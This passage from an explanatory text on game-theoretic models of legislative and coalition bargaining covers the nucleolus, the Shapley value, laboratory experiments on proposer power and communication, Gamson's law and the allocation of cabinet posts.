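|---|---|
| Parties 1 and 2 | 1/5 |
| Parties 1 and 3 | 1/5 |
| Parties 1, 4 and 5 | 3/5 |
| Parties 2, 3 and 4 | 2/5 |
| Parties 2, 3 and 5 | 2/5 |

For each party, the weights on its coalitions add up to 1, so it can propose each coalition with probability equal to that coalition's weight. The members of a coalition S together have a 5/9 chance of being the proposer, so S forms with probability 5/9 times its weight. Adding these probabilities over all the coalitions that contain a given party shows that every party is in government with probability 5/9.

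Write xᵢ for party i's price, which is also its chance of proposing. Whenever party i is in government it receives xᵢ, and as proposer it also keeps the 4/9 left over after everyone's price. Its expected payoff is therefore

5/9 × xᵢ + xᵢ × 4/9 = xᵢ.

The five parties are in equal demand, so none of their prices rises or falls. The same method works for every voting game in which two coalitions with no members in common can't both win.

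The Shapley value generally lacks this property. In the parliament with one two-vote party, it gives the large party ½ and each of the three small parties 1/6. If each party accepts an offer equal to its Shapley value, a small proposer can form a majority by offering the other two small parties 1/3 in total, so it won't offer the large party ½. The large party then receives a share only when it proposes, and since that share is 5/6, it expects ½ only if it proposes 60 per cent of the time.

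Montero's result shows that if recognition probabilities equal the nucleolus, expected payoffs do too, but it doesn't explain why the probabilities would take those values. Voting weights provide a partial explanation. *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2014) finds conditions under which the ratio of two voters' nucleolus shares approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of voters grows and each voter's weight becomes small. In large assemblies that meet these conditions, choosing the proposer with probability proportional to voting weight gives recognition probabilities close to the nucleolus.

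### When the prize depends on who shares it

In the models so far, every winning coalition divides the same prize. More recent models let the prize depend on the coalition's members, who may bring skills or resources. In a 2023 model that Evdokimov describes, a coalition needs a minimum number of members and earns the sum of their productivities. If all players are equally patient and equally likely to propose, raising this minimum never makes expected payoffs less equal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

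Suppose player 1 contributes 2 to any coalition and players 2 and 3 contribute 1 each. If two players are enough for an agreement, expected payoffs approach 2, 1 and 1 as the players become more patient. If player 2 or 3 asked for more than 1, he would take more than he adds, and the others could leave him out. If all three must agree, nobody can be left out, and each expects 4/3.

Casas, Gonzalez-Eiras and Loeper (2026) model a winning coalition that earns a fixed amount plus a bonus for each productive member. They show that when the fixed amount is large relative to the bonus, proposers may include unproductive members and leave out productive ones.

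A three-player example shows how this happens. Players 1 and 2 are productive and player 3 isn't. Any two players can form a winning coalition, which divides a fixed amount of 1 plus a bonus of 0.1 for each productive member. When everyone is patient, if the productive players always chose each other, a proposer would have to offer a productive partner 0.48 but player 3 only 0.21. This gap of 0.27 exceeds the 0.1 that a productive partner adds, so players 1 and 2 would switch to player 3. In equilibrium they choose him about 40 per cent of the time, which raises the amount he must be offered to exactly 0.1 less than theirs. They would always choose each other only if the bonus were at least three-quarters of the fixed amount.

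In Marco Battaglini's 2021 model, the order of events is another source of waste. A party leader chooses a coalition before negotiating how to divide what it earns, so she may avoid the most productive coalition if its members could then demand too much. This can happen even though she can still switch to other partners during the talks.

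## What experiments and coalition governments show

In a laboratory, experimenters can set how patient the bargainers are and how likely each one is to make the first proposal, which nobody can observe in a real legislature. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in a paper also titled *Bargaining in Legislatures*, used this control to test Baron and Ferejohn's model under the closed and open rules. The choice between these rules matters in practice. In the US House of Representatives, restrictive amendment rules covered 15 per cent of bills in 1977–78 and 66 per cent in 1991–92.

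Groups of five students divided $25. Each failed round reduced the sum by 20 per cent, so the discount factor δ was 0.8. Every member wrote down a proposal, and a die roll selected the one the group would consider. Most groups repeated this for fifteen elections. The students received new identity numbers before each election, so they couldn't reward or punish anyone for their behaviour in an earlier one. Four groups used each rule.

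| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's average share | $17 | $8.30 | $13 | $6.21 |
| Next-highest average share | $4 | $6.62 | $6 | $5.47 |
| Proposals that left out two members, last five elections | 100% | 65% | 100% | 4% |
| Elections settled in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

As the model predicts, proposers received more than anyone else and did better under the closed rule, and the open rule caused more delay. But under both rules, proposers received only about half of what the model predicts. They also divided the money almost equally at first. Under the closed rule, only 11 per cent of proposals in the first two elections left out two members, compared with 73 per cent in the last two.

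### Why proposers ask for so little

The votes provide part of the explanation. Members always rejected first-round shares below $4 and almost always accepted shares of $5 or more. Many seem to have treated an equal share, $5, as the least they should accept. In theory, refusing is worth $4 under the closed rule, yet members often turned down offers between $4 and $5. Under the open rule, refusing is worth $6, yet they accepted $5. Attitudes to risk can't explain both results, because members would have to seek risk under the closed rule and avoid it under the open rule.

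This fairness was narrow, since members voted mainly according to their own share and showed little concern for the two people who got nothing.

Partners' refusal of low offers can explain only part of why proposers kept less than $17. Using the observed votes, Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer calculate that a proposer who kept $17 and offered two partners $4 each would have earned only $7.76 on average in the first round, because the proposal would usually have failed. Keeping $15 and offering $5 each would have earned $13.38. Such refusals can therefore explain a drop from $17 to about $15, but proposers who left out two members kept only about $10 in the last five elections.

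A second experiment, with 25 elections, tested whether proposers needed more practice. A graduate student joined each group and followed a programmed strategy that made increasingly unequal proposals. By the last three elections, proposers asked for $12.05 on average. When the programmed player kept $15 and offered two partners $5 each, the partners accepted all three times, but they rejected all three proposals at or close to the theoretical division.

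In *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman (2014) point out that the programmed player's proposals raised that average. They ran a similar game for thirty rounds without such a player. Proposers received an average of 105 out of 250 tokens in the last fifteen rounds, almost the same as in a fifteen-round version and far below the predicted 170. So repetition alone doesn't seem to close the gap, although only thirty people took part in the longer version.

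In these games, an equal share is close to what a voter can expect in theory from refusing an offer, so it is hard to tell which of the two guides the voters. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2003), in *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, separated them by varying how much delay shrank the money. Groups of three divided $30, and a member should have accepted one-third, which is also the equal share, when delay left the sum unchanged, but one-sixth when each delay halved it.

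When delay carried no penalty and members had equal votes, experienced proposers received 55 per cent on average, against a predicted 67 per cent. Members often rejected offers of between a third and a half of the total. Given how they voted, a proposer did best by offering 45 to 50 per cent, so proposers in these groups were asking for about the right amount.

When delay was costly, experienced proposers received 59 per cent of the money, compared with a predicted 83 per cent. Members more readily accepted offers of between a third and a half, and sometimes accepted less than a third. When offered between $6 and $8 out of $30, experienced members voted yes half the time and inexperienced members about a third of the time. An equal share is therefore not always the least that members will accept when delay is costly, but the cost of delay changed the division much less than the theory predicts.

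Other evidence suggests that the value of refusing an offer matters more. In *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Agranov (2020) describes a study by Guillaume Fréchette and Emanuel Vespa in which members' discount factors varied widely. About 90 per cent of votes fitted the rule that members accept any share worth at least as much as refusing. This rule did better than alternatives that ignored the value of refusing.

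But members may not treat the future as the theory assumes. Yves Breitmoser and Jonathan Tan compared a game with unlimited rounds to one that ended after a single refusal and then paid each player the theoretical value of further bargaining. Players who care only about money should behave identically in both games, but the subjects didn't. According to Agranov, the best explanation was that people are more generous once their own payoff exceeds some reference level.

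*Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* suggests that equal splits also occur because the bargaining problem is difficult. A proposer has no choice of partner when there are only two players, but when there are more, a proposer who wants to exploit a weak partner first has to work out who that is.

### What changes when members can talk

In most of these experiments, members couldn't speak to each other before the vote. Agranov and Tergiman added a chat tool to a five-person game with 250 tokens and a δ of 0.8. After the computer had chosen a proposer, members could send public or private messages until the proposal was ready. In the stationary equilibrium, the messages should change nothing, because a promise to vote for a proposal isn't binding.

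In the last five of fifteen rounds, proposers received an average of 144 tokens with chat and 110 without it, compared with a predicted 170. With chat, 90 per cent of proposals left out two members, compared with 78 per cent without it.

Members mostly used chat to tell the proposer privately how much they wanted for their vote. The most common request was 50 tokens, an equal share, but some members asked for as little as 30 and others for 75. Without chat, a proposer has to guess how much each member wants and will often offer more than necessary to be safe. Members usually kept to their requests, voting yes 96 per cent of the time when offered at least the amount they had asked for.

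The messages also let members compete. Proposers tended to choose the two cheapest partners, and a member's chance of being chosen depended more on being among those two than on the exact price. Average prices fell by about 10 tokens between the second round and the last. Members whom the previous proposer had left out lowered their price, but by less than one token on average, so recent exclusion explains little of the fall. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of better information, because the messages provide both.

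Agranov's survey describes a comparison with committees in which everyone must agree. No member of such a committee is replaceable, so undercutting the others is pointless. In a later experiment, Agranov and Tergiman found that conversation in these committees was mostly public and often about fairness, and that it led to more equal divisions and less delay. The effect of chat on proposers' share depends on the voting rule, which would be hard to explain if chat helped proposers only by giving them information.

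The result for majority rule also holds in smaller groups. When Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel had groups of three divide $30, the prediction was that proposers would receive $20. They received $14.60 without communication and between $17.60 and $19 with it.

### Delay and retaliation

In stationary equilibria of the closed-rule game, the first proposal passes however many votes it needs. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg tested this in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* and found that first proposals failed more often in larger groups and when everyone had to agree. Their experiments suggest that requiring unanimity keeps a majority from leaving people out but delays agreement, a trade-off missing from the model.

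Experimenters can test the assumption that players ignore the past by observing what they do after a proposal fails. Richard McKelvey, who ran an early experiment on the model in 1991, suggested that proposers make generous offers because they fear retaliation if the vote fails. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli looked for this retaliation in groups of five in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (2005). When all members had equal votes, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that new proposers treated the failed proposer like any other potential partner.

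But a single experiment may be too small to detect a moderate effect. Baranski and Morton (2021), in *The determinants of multilateral bargaining*, pooled the data from all majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018. They found that members did retaliate against failed proposers and against those who had supported them. The pooled result deserves more weight because it is based on far more failed votes. Such retaliation contradicts stationarity, though the outcomes broadly resemble the stationary prediction. Most agreements came without delay, minimal winning coalitions were the most common type, and proposers demanded more than others received.

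Proposers must expect retaliation for it to explain why they ask for small shares. Baranski and Morton say that this expectation may deter high demands, but members' behaviour after a proposal fails doesn't by itself show what the proposer had expected.

The past matters even more when the same committee repeatedly divides a new budget. Agranov's survey describes an experiment in which a proposer could keep the role as long as a majority supported her. In a stationary equilibrium, members have no reason to reward her or keep her in power. But proposers in the experiment kept the role for long periods by keeping the same partners and giving them similar shares. When a lottery chose each new proposer instead, most committees divided the money equally among all members.

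### Does the protocol matter as much as the theory says?

Fréchette and colleagues' five-player experiment also tested how much the protocol matters, by comparing two ways of bargaining over $60 when delay did not reduce the amount. The offer game follows Baron and Ferejohn's closed rule. In the demand game, players are drawn in random order and each demands an amount for herself. Once the demands of some majority total $60 or less, one of its members can close the deal.

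The demand game should give each member of the winning coalition a share proportional to her voting weight, with no advantage for moving first. The experimenters ran both games with equal votes, and also with one player holding three votes and four players holding one each. The table shows how much experienced first movers received in minimal winning coalitions.

| First mover | Offer game, predicted | Offer game, observed | Demand game, predicted | Demand game, observed |
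|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any player, equal votes | 60% | 40% | 33% | 35% |
| One-vote player with the three-vote player as partner | 57% | 52% | 25% | 35% |
| Three-vote player | 86% | 67% | 75% | 81% |

With equal votes, moving first is worth more in the offer game than in the demand game, as predicted, but the difference is 5 percentage points rather than the predicted 27. The last row is less reliable because only five experienced players held three votes (three in the offer game and two in the demand game). Inexperienced players with three votes did better in the offer game, with 72 per cent against 64 per cent in the demand game. With equal votes, almost all demand games ended in the first stage, but only half to three-fifths of offer games did.

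The choice of partners in the offer game was further from the prediction. Proposers with one vote can form a majority with the three-vote player or with three other small players. In theory, they should choose the large player a quarter of the time, but they did so in more than 70 per cent of minimal winning coalitions. This made sense given what people would accept, because small proposers kept about half the money with the large player but only a third with three small players, who each wanted a reasonable share.

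To test this explanation, the experimenters let the large player take home only a third of what he won, as if he had to share it with two party colleagues. This doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it raises the share he needs to feel fairly paid. He then demanded more, and small proposers chose him only about 40 per cent of the time. A concern for fair shares can therefore change which coalition forms, as well as how its members divide the prize.

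### When coalitions earn different amounts

The core is empty in all these majority games, but not in games with a veto player. A three-member committee in which one member has a veto and needs only one other vote is equivalent to the seller game, so the veto player gets the whole prize in the core, and nearly all of it under the random-proposer rule if the members are patient.

Agranov's survey describes an experiment by John Kagel, Hankyoung Sung and Eyal Winter with three-member committees. Veto players who proposed received more than other proposers, but less than the extreme share the theory predicts. Agreements took longer than in committees without a veto, especially when delay reduced payoffs only slightly, mainly because proposals from the other two members often failed. The experimenters also separated the power to veto from the power to propose and found that the veto was worth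 more, as the theory predicts.

Collins and Etemadidavan (2022), in *Humans and the core partition*, tested whether people form the coalitions that the core predicts. They used glove games, in which a glove has value only as part of a pair. Participants played in an interactive simulation, and core coalitions formed in about 42 per cent of 62 games. This result covers only which coalitions formed, and a player could find the right partners and still agree on a price far from the core.

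Experience may matter more when the game is complicated. *Coalition Formation by Sophisticated Players* compared naive players with knowledgeable ones who were highly motivated to maximize their earnings. The knowledgeable players' payoffs were less equal and varied less, and the two groups differed more in more complex games. In these four-person games, most of which weren't superadditive, a version of the bargaining set predicted payoffs better than several rivals, including Selten's analysis based on equal shares. This is some of the best evidence for the bargaining set, although the experimenters chose these players for their sophistication.

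People also behave differently when they have produced the prize themselves. In experiments by Baranski that Agranov describes, members first decided how much to contribute to a joint project and then bargained over the proceeds by majority vote. In the model, past contributions have no effect on the division, so a selfish player should contribute nothing. In the experiments, contributions rose with experience, and members received shares in proportion to what they had put in. When they bargained before contributing, contributions fell towards zero. A characteristic function records only a coalition's total earnings, so it omits each member's contribution, which mattered to these players.

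### Do extra votes help if they change nothing?

In 1961, the sociologist William Gamson proposed that each member of a coalition receives a share of the payoff proportional to the resources it contributes. Political scientists call this Gamson's law and usually apply it to governments, where it predicts that parties receive cabinet posts in proportion to their seats. A government of two parties with 45 and 9 seats would give 83 per cent of the posts to the larger one.

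Fréchette and colleagues tested Gamson's law in an experiment with three players, two with 45 votes each and one with 9. Any two had a majority, so all three had the same voting weight. Under Gamson's law, the large players should always want the small one as a partner, because it would take the smallest share, and should keep 83 per cent. In the random-proposer model with equal chances to propose, the votes should make no difference.

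The number of votes players held made little difference to the share they asked for. Inexperienced players with 45 votes asked for 53 per cent and those with 9 votes asked for 48 per cent. With experience, the figures were 53 and 52 per cent. When the chance of proposing instead depended on votes, the large players invited the small one more often, as the model predicts. Experienced large players included the small player in 77 per cent of their proposals and the other large player in 47 per cent. These figures total more than 100 per cent because some proposals included both.

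Experimental results differ on whether proposers have an advantage. Daniel Diermeier and Rebecca Morton found none in a game that ended after five rounds, and shares were proportional to votes or more equal. Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer had more observations, but concede that the designs differ too much to explain the disagreement without further experiments.

Extra resources can even be a handicap. In *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation*, Wissink, van Beest and colleagues (2021) replicated an old finding that the player with the most resources is often left out, both in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. Strong players claimed larger shares because they had brought more. Weak players expected this and turned to each other from the start. Differences in demands largely disappeared with experience among Fréchette and colleagues' players, so the handicap may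 also shrink as people learn that extra resources give no extra power.

*Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* (2025) tested whether players do better if they think about the others' point of view. In 242 online groups of three, participants played the owners of transport companies of different sizes, any two of which could form a winning coalition. The experimenters encouraged about half the groups to take the others' perspective. Players who scored higher on a measure of perspective-taking tended to do better, but encouraging it did not improve results. The high scorers may therefore have succeeded because of some other skill that tends to go with perspective-taking.

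### Cabinet posts and the missing bonus

Students who divide small sums in experiments lack the experience, expert staff and high stakes of politicians. An experiment can show whether people behave as a model predicts when its rules hold, but not whether parties follow those rules. To test that, researchers study coalition governments, where one party usually leads the talks. If this party acts like Baron and Ferejohn's proposer, it should receive more than its share of cabinet posts.

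Paul Warwick and James Druckman (2001) didn't find this bonus in most of their analyses. Even when they accounted for the importance of each ministry, parties received posts roughly in proportion to the seats they contributed. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2003) analysed similar data but measured each party's strength by its voting weight, and found an advantage for the proposer.

In the 45-45-9 parliament, whether a party appears to receive a bonus depends on the measure used. Suppose a 45-seat party forms a government with the 9-seat party and keeps two-thirds of the posts. That is less than its 83 per cent share of the coalition's seats, but 17 percentage points more than the half implied by the two parties' equal voting weight. If large parties lead most negotiations, an analysis based on seats will tend to miss their advantage.

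Fréchette and colleagues showed that regressions can miss the proposer's advantage, using simulated players who followed the Baron-Ferejohn equilibrium exactly. The players had equal votes in half the elections and 45, 45 and 9 votes in the other half, with chances of proposing in proportion to their votes. In a standard regression on these data, a player's share of the payoff rose with its proportion of the coalition's votes, which looks like support for Gamson's law. When a second regression included a separate term for the proposer's bonus, the estimate was about 4 percentage points per unit of vote share and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although every simulated proposer had kept twice as much as its partner.

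The relationship between votes and shares is stronger in real cabinets than in these simulations. Fréchette and colleagues suggest this is because real parliaments often have many parties, and seats then usually approximate voting weight well. Parties also deal with each other repeatedly and have to find partners whose policies they can accept. Either could make the division more equal, but the model includes neither.

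Even with better measures of strength, cabinet posts alone may never reveal how parties bargain, and researchers may need to observe the negotiations themselves. In the later five-player study, Fréchette and colleagues ran the regressions from both sides of the cabinet debate on data from their offer and demand games. The regressions correctly identified which game had produced the data when simulated players followed the theory, but not when real people played, because people behaved too similarly in the two games. In both games, the estimates from real players closely resembled those for real governments.
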